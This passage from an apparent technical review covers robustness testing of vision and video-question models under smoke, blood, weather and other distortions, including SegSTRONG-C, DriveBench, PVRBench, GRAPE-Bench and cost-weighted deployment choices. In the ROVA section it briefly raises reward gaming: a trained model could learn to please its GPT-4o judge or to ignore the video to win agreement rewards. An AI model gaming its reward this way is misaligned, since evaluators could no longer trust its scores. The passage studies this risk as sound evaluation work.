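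Norm-based training may have helped so little because real video frames differ by much more than adversarial attacks usually allow. Gu and colleagues compared 10,000 pairs of frames taken 66 milliseconds apart. On average, the pixel value that changed most moved by 213 of the 255 grey levels. Of the pairs that made a network fail, fewer than 0.01 per cent had a largest change of 16 grey levels or less, a generous limit for an adversarial attack.

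Human review modestly reduced the best network's measured drop, from 16.2 to 14.6 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 10.0 to 8.2 on YTBB-Robust. Most of the failures therefore occurred on frames that people considered nearly identical.

### Confounding in surgical footage

Smoke builds up and clears over several seconds, during which the surgeon keeps working, so neighbouring frames are little help. An invented example shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. Suppose that smoke has no effect at all on a model that outlines instruments. The model scores 0.95 when an instrument is in open view and 0.80 when its tip is buried in tissue. If the tip is buried in 10 per cent of the clear frames and 80 per cent of the smoky ones, the averages are

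clear: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.935

smoky: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.83

Smoke appears to lower the model's score by more than ten points. Comparing only frames with the tip in the same position would remove the error caused by differences in tip position, but this method works only for differences that someone has recorded.

Some researchers pair smoky frames with clear ones from the same operation. *Self-Supervised Video Desmoking for Laparoscopic Surgery* (2024) collects 486 clips from 40 patients and uses the last frame before the surgeon switches on a high-energy device as the clear view. The instruments can move after that, so a mask drawn on the clear frame may not fit the smoky ones. Another dataset, Vivo, has 961 pairs of frames from 63 prostate operations. *Rethinking Surgical Smoke* (2025) reports that the frames in each pair were aligned using optical flow. Such pairs may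 under-represent thick smoke, because optical flow has to match the same tissue in both frames.

Other datasets contain real distortions without clean versions of the same clips. *BleedOrigin* (2025) covers endoscopic operations on the lining of the gut, with clips that show camera shake, reflections, water flushing and obscured bleeding. As with UCF101-DS, a low score for one of these conditions does not show that the condition caused the errors. Judging severity is another problem. *SurgVisAgent* (2025) uses real smoky frames from hysterectomies and assumes that the smoke in all of them is severe.

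### A robot that repeats its movements

SegSTRONG-C, a dataset and competition from 2024, avoids confounding by making a surgical robot repeat the same movements under different conditions. Ding and colleagues recorded it in four steps:

1. An operator steers two arms of a da Vinci surgical robot by remote control, and software records the movement.
2. The robot repeats the movement in front of a black background. Software outlines the arms in this easy video, and people correct the outlines where needed.
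3. The robot repeats the movement over animal tissue with a clear view.
4. It does so again with different tissue, with smoke from a fog machine, with fake blood, and with the camera light turned down.

The arms follow the same path each time, so the outlines from step 2 are correct for every version. Any error in the replay would misplace the outlines, but it must be small, because the best networks match the outlines almost perfectly.

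The dataset has 17 movements of 30 seconds each, filmed by two cameras at 10 frames per second. Entrants received 11 movements for training, all with a clear view, and three for validation, each in two versions, one with a clear view and one with changed tissue. The organisers kept the last three for the test with smoke, blood and dim light.

The main score is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

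TP is the number of pixels correctly marked as instrument, FP the number wrongly marked and FN the number missed. Dice is more lenient than intersection over union. In the earlier example of a 10-pixel-wide instrument with a mask 2 pixels out of place, Dice is 0.80 and intersection over union is 0.67.

Ding and colleagues trained six networks on the clear clips. They also tested SAM 2 and its successor SAM 3, which outline whatever a user points to. The table gives mean Dice scores over five runs, except for the last row, which gives a single result.

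| Model | Clear view | Changed tissue | Blood | Smoke | Dim light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet++ | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| nnUNet | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Mask2Former | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| SegFormer | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| SETR | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| SAM 2, with clicks | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
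| SAM 3, with clicks | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| SAM 3, with a written description | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

UNet++ and nnUNet performed equally well when the view was clear, but UNet++ scored 18 points higher when there was blood. A test on clean video would not have shown this difference. The errors also differed by condition. Models sometimes mistook patches of white smoke for instruments, and they missed parts of instruments that were covered by blood. In dim light they made both kinds of error.

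### The competition results

Ten teams submitted a model. The winners' published average Dice score over blood, smoke and dim light is 0.9394. It combines the best result for each condition, and those results came from two teams. Each of those teams averaged about 0.93 on its own. The organisers' comparison model, a standard U-Net, averaged 0.79.

One of the two teams, ICVS-2AI, trained a network on 1,496 clear and 220 smoky images from real surgeries to turn clear frames into smoky ones. The team then trained nnUNet on both the original frames and the smoky versions. This model scored 0.97 on smoke and also had the best result in dim light, 0.91, without special training for darkness. The other team, UBCRCL, added simulated fog, darkness and obstructions, and gave its model an estimate of the depth at each pixel.

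The entrants knew which distortions to expect, though they had no recordings of them. Their scores therefore measure how well a team can prepare for known distortions, and are little evidence of how models handle distortions that nobody foresaw. Each entry was also a single trained model, so Ding and colleagues used the comparison between teams only as a source of ideas, which they then tested in controlled experiments.

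### Augmentation, pretraining and model size

In these experiments, Ding and colleagues changed one thing at a time in UNet++ and Mask2Former. The table gives the results for UNet++. General augmentation applies a standard set of image changes to the training pictures. The simulated distortions are red ellipses for blood, cloud-like patterns for smoke, and lower brightness and contrast.

| UNet++ | Clear view | Blood | Smoke | Dim light |
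|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Without general augmentation | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Without pretraining | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| With simulated distortions added | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Trained on recordings of the tested condition | – | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

General augmentation made the largest difference, although it does not imitate smoke or blood. Pretraining helped with blood and dim light but hardly at all with smoke. Without pretraining, Mask2Former scored 0.31 under every condition, including a clear view, so it had evidently learned nothing from the images.

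Larger versions of the two networks were barely more robust than smaller ones. This agrees with Schiappa and colleagues' results for action recognition, but the comparison here is better controlled because the versions share a design and training data.

The last two rows of the table show how well simulated distortions can replace recorded ones in training. Simulated smoke improved UNet++ about three quarters as much as recorded smoke did, and improved Mask2Former just as much. Red ellipses, used to simulate blood, worked less well. They gave Mask2Former about half of the possible improvement and UNet++ almost none, though UNet++ had little to gain.

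Training on recordings also helps to show whether a model fails because smoke looks unfamiliar or because the smoke hides the instruments. After training on recorded smoke, UNet++ did as well as it had with a clear view, so the instruments must still have been visible enough to outline. In dim light, both networks stayed below their clear-view scores even after training on recordings, which suggests that the picture was missing some of the information. An evaluator can use the same experiment to find out whether better training would help or the system needs a better camera or light.

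Closing the gap for smoke took about a fifth as many recorded frames as were in the clear training set, while blood took about four fifths as many. Adding only smoky footage also improved results for blood and dim light, which may explain why ICVS-2AI did so well in the dark.

Ding and colleagues repeated part of the study on CholecTrack20, a dataset of real operations with natural smoke and bleeding. They used YOLOv11, a detector that draws boxes around instruments. Training it without general augmentation lowered its mAP from 0.76 to 0.61 on the whole test set and from 0.74 to 0.50 on frames with both smoke and blood. Adding simulated smoke and blood to the training footage made almost no difference on smoky frames, probably because the footage already contained real smoke.

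### What the replayed scenes leave out

In SegSTRONG-C, the robot's arms move above dead tissue without cutting or burning it. This keeps smoke separate from surgical action, but it also means the clips lack the difficult views in which smoke usually appears. In a real operation, an instrument's tip may be buried in tissue, covered in blood and surrounded by smoke at the same time, whereas SegSTRONG-C applies one distortion at a time. Fog from a machine may also look different from the smoke of burning tissue, and the dataset has no measured scale of severity.

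The test set is also small, because its 1,800 frames per condition come from three movements filmed with a single arrangement of camera and robot. A bootstrap that resamples whole movements has only ten possible combinations. The published standard deviations, which are below 0.01 for some models, measure how scores vary between training runs or random choices of clicks, but not how much they would vary with other movements or another camera.

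The organisers released the test clips in October 2024, so anyone testing a newer model should check whether its training data included them.

### SAM 2 with recorded and simulated distortions

Two studies from August 2024 tested SAM 2 on surgical video and reached different conclusions about which distortions matter. Shen, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Non-adversarial Robustness of the Segment Anything Model 2*, used the SegSTRONG-C recordings. They marked the instruments with ten clicks in the first frame, and the model tracked them through the remaining 299. The Dice score was 0.91 with a clear view, 0.86 with blood, 0.87 with smoke and 0.44 in dim light.

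Yu and colleagues also applied their simulated distortions to video of real operations, prompting SAM 2 with one click in the first frame. Intersection over union was 65 per cent both on clean video and under the strongest change in brightness, but fell to 18 per cent under the strongest Gaussian noise. Shen and colleagues found that SAM 2 copes badly with poor lighting, the opposite of what this brightness result might suggest.

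The two studies appear to conflict mostly because of the distortion's name. In the ImageNet-C software that Yu and colleagues used, "brightness" makes a picture brighter, while the SegSTRONG-C team turned the light down. The nearest simulated equivalent is probably reduced contrast, which lowered the score to 25 per cent at its strongest setting. Dimming a real light can also add sensor noise, and noise was the most damaging group of distortions in the simulated test.

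Some of the simulated results are hard to interpret. The strongest frost raised the score to 70 per cent, above the clean score, and impulse noise did more harm at level 1 than at level 3. The model starts from only one click, so a small change in the first frame may determine whether it follows the right object, and an error there lasts for the whole video. When Yu and colleagues instead gave the model a correct box around each instrument in every frame, it scored 68 per cent under the strongest noise. Much of the drop in score in the video test may therefore come from losing track of the instrument.

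The clicks used to prompt the model also affect scores on recorded distortions. Shen and colleagues found that adding new clicks in every frame lowered the score on smoky clips from 0.87 to 0.79, perhaps because the clicks were random and some were badly placed. Ding and colleagues later reported 0.73 for SAM 2 on smoke, with ten clicks in the first frame. Their five runs with different clicks varied by about 0.002, so the gap between the two studies must have another cause, such as a different version of the model or software. Running the older model again is therefore more reliable than comparing a new model with a published score.

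### Paired recordings from 2026

In *Seeing Through Smoke*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,817 pairs of smoky and clear pictures with a da Vinci robot. They placed pig organs in a sealed chamber, fixed the camera in place, filled the chamber with smoke from a fog machine and then sucked the smoke out. The smoke thickened and thinned gradually, so the set covers a range of densities that SegSTRONG-C lacks. But the scene has to stay still for the pictures to match, so the set cannot test how well a model follows a moving instrument.

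The team used the set to test whether removing smoke with software helps other models. Their method made the pictures look more like the clear originals but hardly changed the models' accuracy. SAM 3's intersection over union was 81.2 per cent on the smoky pictures and 81.5 per cent after smoke removal. The average error in estimated depth rose from 47 to 49 millimetres. An operator who plans to clean up video before giving it to a model should therefore measure the model's accuracy as well as picture quality.

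Like a flip rate, these scores measure changed answers rather than correctness, because the reference masks are SAM 3's own output on the clear pictures. SegSTRONG-C avoids this problem by taking its masks from a separate recording and having people check them.

Two cameras can also record a pair at the same moment, so nothing has to be repeated. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) does this for models that control robots from camera pictures and written instructions. It uses synchronised cameras in different positions, so the correct action is the same for both views. An evaluator could adapt the method to lens faults by mounting two cameras side by side and smearing or wetting one lens. Filming first with both lenses clean would show how much of the difference comes from the cameras' positions. This works during real operations or drives,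 but only for faults in the camera itself, since smoke or rain in the scene would affect both recordings.

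## Testing models that answer questions about video

Distorting a video doesn't change the question asked about it. The question often contains enough information for a good guess, so a model may keep its accuracy in fog because it was hardly using the video anyway. The output is also harder to score because a fluent explanation can be wrong, and some errors matter more than others, such as missing a pedestrian compared with miscounting parked cars.

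### Guessing from the question

Most cars in driving footage are going straight ahead, so a model can answer many questions about traffic correctly by guessing "going ahead" without using the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can score by such guessing. They tested twelve models on DriveBench, a benchmark of questions about driving scenes that uses single images instead of clips. The models saw clean images, images with 15 kinds of distortion, and a completely black image. The table gives accuracy on 200 questions about how an object is moving. Each question had three options, so random guesses would be right a third of the time.

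| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The first four models did about as well without a picture as with one. Each question names a camera and a position in the image, which is already a clue to where the object is going. These models are old, but comparing scores with and without a picture is still useful, because even a distortion that hides everything should lower a model's score only by about the difference between the two. GPT-4o has no such difference, so its steady score under distortion is no evidence of robustness. On questions about the car's own next movement, people's score fell from 69.5 on clean images to 54.1 on distorted ones, while GPT-4o's fell from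 45.4 to 44.3.

Two models scored well below chance with a black image. Some of their replies may have been refusals, which a multiple-choice test counts as errors. When Xie and colleagues named the distortion in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4 to 14 points for 14 of the 15 distortions, and models more often replied that they could not tell. In a car, "cannot tell" may be the best answer. Evaluators can offer it as an option and report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

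As in the action-recognition tests, a model that uses little information from the video may also be little affected by missing frames. *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranked 23 models on several abilities. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked first for perceiving and reasoning about video but 21st for robustness to missing or reordered frames. Oryx-34B ranked 20th for perception and reasoning but first for robustness.

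### Explanations that sound right

Xie and colleagues had GPT-3.5 mark answers to open questions against a detailed scheme. On questions about what would happen next and what the car should do, GPT-4o earned about 96 per cent as many marks without any images as it did with clean ones. Advice such as "keep a safe distance" suits almost any street. In one example with simulated water on the lens, most of the answers mentioned traffic signals and pedestrians that were not visible in the images.

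The marks also depended on the information GPT-3.5 was given as the marker. One answer earned 86 out of 100 when GPT-3.5 had only the marking scheme, the correct answer and the model's answer. The mark fell to 65 when the question was added, and to 60 when a description of the object was added as well. Counting the words that an answer shares with the correct one is less reliable still. DriveLM, a model trained on the same kind of questions, scored far higher than GPT-4o on that measure, mostly because it had learned the expected phrasing, but it received lower marks.

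A more direct check is to change the evidence the model cites. For example, if a model explains that the car must stop because a pedestrian is crossing, the evaluator can cover the pedestrian in every frame and ask again. If the new explanation still mentions the pedestrian, it did not come from the video.

### Detecting edits

Agarwal, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *MVTamperBench*, test whether models can detect tampering in a video. They altered one second in the middle of 3,487 videos in five ways: removing it, covering part of it with a black rectangle, turning it upside down, repeating it, or replacing it with footage from another video. They tested 45 models on the resulting 17,435 clips and the originals. Their score, F1, combines the share of edited clips that a model flags with the share of flagged clips that were edited. InternVL2.5-8B scored 0.72, only slightly above the 0.67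 that a model would get by always answering "yes" on equal numbers of edited and original clips. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 0.009 because it missed almost all the edits. Model size had practically no correlation with the score, but the wording of the question mattered a lot. VILA1.5-40B scored 0.88 when the question listed the possible signs of tampering and 0.46 when it asked about tampering in general. These scores don't measure how well a model answers questions about an edited clip, since a model can miss a deleted second and still describe the rest correctly.

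### PVRBench

He, Boo and Yoon test whether a model's answers about a video stay correct when the video is distorted. Their benchmark, PVRBench, has more than 51,000 questions about roughly 9,000 videos. It uses twelve styles of distortion, including the masks and shuffled frames questioned earlier. The table gives results for six models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Distorted accuracy | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy lost |
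|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 62% | 55% | 7 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 51% | 8 | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 44% | 9 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57% | 45% | 12 | 21% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 46% | 31% | 15 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51% | 33% | 18 | 35% |

The paper's headline losses, 11 to 17 per cent for proprietary models and up to 35 per cent for open ones, are therefore relative. A reader who took the 35 per cent as percentage points would think Qwen2.5-VL-7B had fallen to 16 per cent, half its actual score. The summary figures also vary within the paper. One passage gives the overall range as 12 to 35 per cent, and the largest loss in reasoning quality is 28 per cent in one place and 26 per cent in another.

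Blocking part of the view harmed every model's performance the most. The main results include no run without the video, so it is less clear how much of the remaining accuracy came from it. If guessing gave 25 per cent accuracy, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would have retained 31 per cent of its performance after correcting for guessing, and GPT-4o 76 per cent, compared with 65 and 86 per cent uncorrected. The true guessing level may differ, since some questions ask for a number.

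### How ROVA rewards agreement

He, Boo and Yoon also present a training method, ROVA, which shows the model a clean and a distorted version of each video. The model answers the same question about both. Its response to the clean version serves as a fixed reference, and training adjusts how it responds to the distorted one. The reward has three parts:

reward = format + correctness + agreement

The format reward is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the agreement reward, a separate language model rates how closely the reasoning and final answer match those for the clean video. The model being trained writes several responses to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. ROVA also skips examples that the model already handles well and saves very difficult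 ones for later.

Rewarding agreement alone would favor a model that ignored the video, just as scoring models by a low flip rate would. Adding a reward for correctness discourages this only when the model guesses wrong. A correct guess earns both rewards, so training questions, like test questions, need to be checked to see whether a model can guess the answer without the video.

ROVA raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent on distorted clips and from 51 to 53 per cent on clean ones. It raised the accuracy of Embodied-R, a model already trained to reason about video, from 42 to 50 per cent on distorted clips. ROVA also helped with kinds of distortion left out of training. A larger model trained only on weather and obstructions answered about 54 per cent of questions correctly under changed lighting and 53 per cent under camera shake, about 7 points better than the same model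 trained with random masks. But the same software produced all these distortions, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the method would work with real rain or a real shaking camera.

The reported gains in reasoning quality are weaker evidence because GPT-4o is both the default judge of agreement during training and the judge the paper names for scoring reasoning on the benchmark. A model may learn to write in a way that GPT-4o scores highly. Using a different judge for the final test, or having people score a sample, would reduce this risk.

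### GRAPE-Bench

PVRBench relies on simulated distortions. GRAPE-Bench, which He, Zhang and colleagues released in November 2026, also includes driving footage from real bad weather. Its synthetic part has 10,841 distorted videos, each paired with a clean version. Simulated rain, snow, darkness and fog are applied to videos of road accidents, and eight other distortions are applied to scenes from daily life. The real part has 572 driving videos: 190 in rain, 153 at night, 109 in snow, 100 in fog and 20 in other conditions.

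Every video comes with three multiple-choice questions. The first is about a main object or event, the second is about a detail such as how a vehicle moves, and the third requires combining several observations. For one video of a rainy junction, the questions are whether the car stopped for a red light, how a two-wheeler moved relative to its lane, and how many vehicles were queuing on the left. Nine in ten models got the question about the queue wrong.

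Software generated the synthetic questions and checked that a language model could not answer them without the video. That check left out the answer options, which can give away the answer, so the usual test without video is still needed. For the real footage, people wrote the questions or revised AI drafts, and checked each answer against the video.

All 23 models tested on the synthetic clips lost between 7.8 and 11.4 points of accuracy. The next table gives the average loss, in points, for each distortion.

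| Distortion | All questions | First level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured glass | 20.1 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Defocus | 14.1 | 17.5 | 10.6 |
| Low bitrate | 11.0 | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| Wet lens | 10.6 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Underexposure | 9.6 | 11.8 | 7.4 |
| Snow | 9.5 | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| Rain | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Fog | 8.7 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| Motion blur | 7.1 | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| Darkness | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
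| Overexposure | 5.7 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Bit errors | 4.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Obscured glass harmed every model more than any other distortion did. The ranking of the distortions may depend on the chosen settings, because each distortion has only one strength and different distortions were applied to different videos.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate model on the real footage, with 87.8 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 86.4. Kimi K3, the best model with openly available weights, reached 85.4. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.0 per cent in fog and 86.3 in rain but, as with UCF101-DS, there are no paired clean clips, which would be needed to measure how the weather affected accuracy.

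### Reversed rankings

Gemma 4-31B was more accurate than Cosmos-Reason2-32B in all four simulated driving conditions and less accurate in all four real ones. He, Zhang and colleagues caution that the scenes and questions also differed between the two sets, so the realism of the weather may not be the cause. Their results for the clean accident videos offer another way to check this. The table shows Gemma's lead in points, with negative values where Cosmos-Reason2 was ahead.

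| Condition | Same accident videos, clean | With simulated weather | Real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2.9 | 5.6 | −7.4 |
| Snow | 2.3 | 3.4 | −5.2 |
| Darkness | 3.9 | 6.9 | −7.0 |
| Fog | 3.3 | 7.0 | −5.3 |

Gemma already led by about 3 points on these videos before the simulated weather was added, which is more than half of its lead afterward. It would have kept that 3-point lead if the simulated weather had affected both models equally, but this would not explain why it trails by about 6 points on the real footage. Either real weather harms Gemma much more than Cosmos-Reason2, or Gemma is worse at the scenes and questions in the real footage. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because they include no clear-weather footage from the same sources.

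Chance probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. Cosmos-Reason2 leads by 6.3 points over all the real videos. If exactly one model was right on a quarter of the questions, the margin of error would be about 2 points, or 4 if the three questions about each video also always went the same way. The gap in snow alone could be due to chance, since it is based on only 109 videos.

Such reversals are also the exception. Across the 23 models, accuracy in simulated driving conditions has a correlation of about 0.86 with accuracy on real footage. The synthetic test therefore ranks models roughly correctly, but it is a poor guide for choosing between two with similar scores. Every reversal that He, Zhang and colleagues highlight between models from different families involves Cosmos-Reason2. On real footage, both sizes of Cosmos-Reason2 score between 5 and 6 points above a straight line fitted through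 all the models, further than any other model.

The number of frames each model sees may be part of the reason. Cosmos-Reason2 takes two frames per second, so a 30-second clip gives it 60 frames, while Gemma receives 32. All eight models limited to 32 frames in the synthetic test scored roughly 2 to 5 points lower on real footage than the line predicts. None of the other fifteen fell short by much more than 1 point. This suggests that the frame limit matters but doesn't prove it, because models from one developer usually share both a frame limit and much of their training. VITA-1.5 also lies close to the line even though it takes at most 16 frames. Giving every model the same 32 frames of the real clips would be a simple test of this explanation.

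To isolate the effect of weather, an evaluator needs footage of the same streets in clear and bad conditions. Boreas, one of the sources of the real footage, covers a single route repeatedly over a year. The evaluator could add simulated snow to the clear drives, ask the same kinds of question about the simulated and real snowy drives, and compare how much accuracy each model loses in the two cases. Traffic would still differ from day to day, but the roads, the camera and the style of question would stay the same.

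### From synthetic training to real footage

Synthetic clips can be useful for training even if they rank models imperfectly. He, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 30,924 questions about distorted clips, teaching it only to choose the correct option. They used no real footage for training or for choosing the settings. Averaged over three training runs, the model's accuracy on the real footage rose from 76.7 to 81.1 per cent, with gains in all four conditions, from 2.8 points in fog to 5.5 in rain.

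In a second method, the model wrote out its reasoning about a distorted clip while a fixed copy that had the clean clip and the correct answer supplied a target for each word. This raised the score from 78.1 to 80.4 per cent, starting from a version of the model that had already learned from written reasoning.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice with distortions, because the training also gave the model practice with multiple-choice questions about driving. The largest gain was on the third-level questions, which often involve counting or the order of events. A model trained on the same questions with clean clips would show what the distortions contributed, but the comparison does not include one.

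Fitting the synthetic clips more closely could undo the benefit. With a high learning rate, which makes each training step larger, accuracy on synthetic validation clips rose from 85.7 per cent after half a pass through the data to 87.4 per cent after two passes. Over the same period, accuracy on real footage fell from 77.8 to 75.0 per cent, below that of the untrained model. With a much lower learning rate, accuracy after two passes was almost the same on synthetic clips, at 87.3 per cent, but was 81.8 per cent on real footage.

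The second model was nearly 7 points better on real video, but a developer who looked only at the synthetic scores would have had no reason to prefer it. Developers therefore need some real footage to choose settings. Because that footage becomes part of tuning, they need different videos for the final test, preferably from another source.

### Questions that matter for safety

Overall accuracy on GRAPE-Bench gives the three levels equal weight, so good results on difficult questions can offset errors on basic ones. On real footage, Kimi K3 scores 85.4 per cent overall and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 83.2. But on first-level questions, such as whether a pedestrian is present, Kimi K3 scores 86.7 per cent and Qwen's model scores 89.5, which is about 76 errors against 60. This first-level gap is close to the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that Qwen's model is better at basic questions,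 but it isn't visible in the overall scores.

A second experiment shows more clearly that two versions of a model with nearly the same overall score can differ noticeably on basic questions. He, Zhang and colleagues left Qwen3.5-9B's weights unchanged and added a learned set of numbers to its internal activity, with a dial that favours either first-level or third-level questions. On simulated driving conditions, turning the dial from one end to the other raised first-level accuracy from 81.4 to 88.4 per cent and lowered third-level accuracy from 69.8 to 64.3 per cent, while overall accuracy stayed between 76.5 and 78.8 per cent. The test had only 129 videos, so the first-level gain amounts to nine questions. On real footage, first-level accuracy rose less, from 79.7 to 82.4 per cent.

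Difficulty is only a rough proxy for importance. To measure importance, the team had Claude Opus 5.5 rate each question about the real footage from 0 to 100 for its relevance to safety. The average ratings were 73 for the first level, 65 for the second and 52 for the third. GPT-6 Sol gave higher ratings but ranked the questions in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.93).

The two models could agree and both be wrong, since each saw only the question and its options, not the video. For example, whether a nearby car is moving matters a great deal if that car is about to cut in, but very little if it is behind a barrier. For 164 of the 572 videos, Claude Opus 5.5 did not rate the first-level question above the third-level one. An evaluator of a driving assistant should therefore have people who know the system watch the clips and mark the questions for which a wrong answer would change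 what the car or driver does. The evaluator should then report accuracy on those questions alongside overall accuracy.

Testers also need to sort wrong answers by their consequences. Reporting a clear crossing when a pedestrian is stepping out could lead to a collision, while reporting a pedestrian who is not there causes needless braking. Multiple-choice accuracy counts these errors equally. If fog makes a model miss more pedestrians but raise fewer false alarms, its accuracy may not change. Counting the two kinds of error separately for each distortion would reveal the shift.

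## Judging a deployed system from the results

A table of scores shows how often a model errs in fog or in rain, but an operator deciding whether to release the model needs to know how often the whole system will go wrong in its own operating conditions. That depends on how much fog there is, what consequences an error in fog has, and what the system does with an uncertain answer.

### Weighting by frequency

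Suppose a company is choosing between two models for a driving assistant that it will sell in a dry city and a wet one. The figures in this example are invented.

| Condition | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Share of footage, dry city | Share of footage, wet city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 93% | 80% | 60% |
| Rain | 80% | 86% | 10% | 25% |
| Night | 82% | 87% | 8% | 10% |
| Fog | 60% | 78% | 2% | 5% |

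On the plain average of the three distortions, B leads by 83.7 to 74.0. But that average gives fog as much weight as rain and leaves out clear weather, when the cars do most of their driving. To estimate accuracy in one city, the evaluator multiplies each score by that condition's share of the footage and adds up the results:

S = Σₖ wₖ A(k)

Here A(k) is the accuracy in condition k, including clear weather, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. For the dry city, this gives

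A: 0.80 × 95 + 0.10 × 80 + 0.08 × 82 + 0.02 × 60 = 91.8

B: 0.80 × 93 + 0.10 × 86 + 0.08 × 87 + 0.02 × 78 = 91.5

A is now slightly ahead. In the wet city, the same calculation gives 88.2 for A and 89.9 for B.

A's lead in the dry city would disappear if fog made up 3.2 per cent of the footage there instead of 2 per cent, with the extra fog replacing clear weather. The test may also be too small to separate the models. With 1,000 clips per condition, and models that disagree on one clear clip in ten and one distorted clip in five, the margin of error for the gap between them is about 1.6 points in the dry city and 1.4 in the wet one. B's lead of 1.7 points in the wet city is therefore just outside the margin of error, while A's lead of 0.2 in the dry city is well within it.

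The weights should be based on the same unit as the score. If the score is the share of pedestrians that the model detects, fog should be weighted by the number of pedestrians present in it rather than by hours, because fewer people may be out walking in fog. The conditions also must not overlap, so a rainy night needs its own row.

Severity levels also need to be weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose B's 78 per cent in fog is the plain average of 90, 86, 80, 72 and 62 per cent at severity levels 1 to 5. If 50 per cent of the city's fog is at level 1 and 25, 15, 7 and 3 per cent is at levels 2 to 5, B's expected accuracy in fog is 85 per cent.

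### Unequal costs and minimum scores

Frequency weights treat every error as equally bad. To allow for differences, the evaluator can give an error in condition k a cost cₖ and compare expected costs:

expected cost = Σₖ wₖ cₖ (1 − A(k))

In the dry city, A makes 82.4 errors per thousand clips, including 8 in fog, and B makes 84.8, including 4.4 in fog. If an error in fog is three times as harmful as any other, the weighted totals are 98.4 for A and 93.6 for B, so B is the better choice. A factor of this size is plausible, since the Federal Highway Administration's figures for human drivers show three times as many deaths per crash in low visibility as in rain.

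The company only needs to decide whether an error in fog is more than about 1.7 times as bad as an error elsewhere. If it is, B is better. People who can't agree on an exact factor may still agree that it is above 1.7.

The same approach works for different kinds of error within one condition. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 foggy clips show a pedestrian in the car's path. At one alarm threshold, the model misses 20 of them and raises 200 false alarms, so it is right on 78 per cent of the clips. At a stricter threshold, it misses 60 and raises 120 false alarms, so it is right on 82 per cent. The first threshold has lower accuracy but is better if missing a pedestrian is more than twice as bad as braking unnecessarily.

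An average can still hide a dangerous failure in a rare condition. In the dry city, if A's accuracy in fog fell from 60 per cent to zero, its weighted score would drop by only 1.2 points. The company should therefore also set a minimum score for each family before it sees the results. With a minimum of 75 per cent, A fails in fog and B passes.

Whether B's score is enough to pass depends on the number of clips. If it scored 78 per cent on 100 independent foggy clips, the lower end of a one-sided 95 per cent interval is 71 per cent, which is below the minimum. With the same score on about 520 clips, the lower end would reach 75 per cent. When no model reaches the minimum, the company can improve the model, add another sensor or, if the car can detect fog, switch the assistant off in those conditions.

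### From the model to the whole system

Most systems process the model's output before acting on it, and many combine outputs over time. If a model is right on 80 per cent of frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames is right 94 per cent of the time. But errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, especially in fog, so voting may help little. Combining outputs also delays the reaction. A system that produces ten outputs a second and waits for three matching ones reacts 0.2 seconds later than one that acts on the first, and a car on a motorway travels about six metres in that time.

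A second sensor helps most when it detects obstacles that the first one misses. Suppose that a camera misses 20 per cent of obstacles in fog and a radar misses 10 per cent. Both will miss 2 per cent of obstacles if their failures are unrelated, but 10 per cent if the radar misses only obstacles that the camera also misses. Dirt on a camera lens does not affect the radar, while wet snow may cover both sensors. Adding simulated fog to the video while leaving the radar data clean would make the combination look better than it is. Recordings from both sensors in the same bad weather avoid this problem.

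Human review can catch errors if the reviewer has enough information and time. A moderator reviewing a repeatedly re-encoded video sees the same damaged copy as the forgery detector, and people did badly on such clips in the survey by Liu and colleagues. A driver supervising a driving assistant can see the road directly but may have only a second or two to react.

To measure the effect of these safeguards, the evaluator should run the clean and distorted clips through the complete system and score its final actions. For a driving assistant, the evaluator would count late or unnecessary braking instead of wrong labels.

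### Systems that may abstain

Some systems can decline to answer, pass a case to a person, or stop. They may do this when the model's own confidence is low or when a separate check finds that the video is too poor. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = clips accepted / all clips

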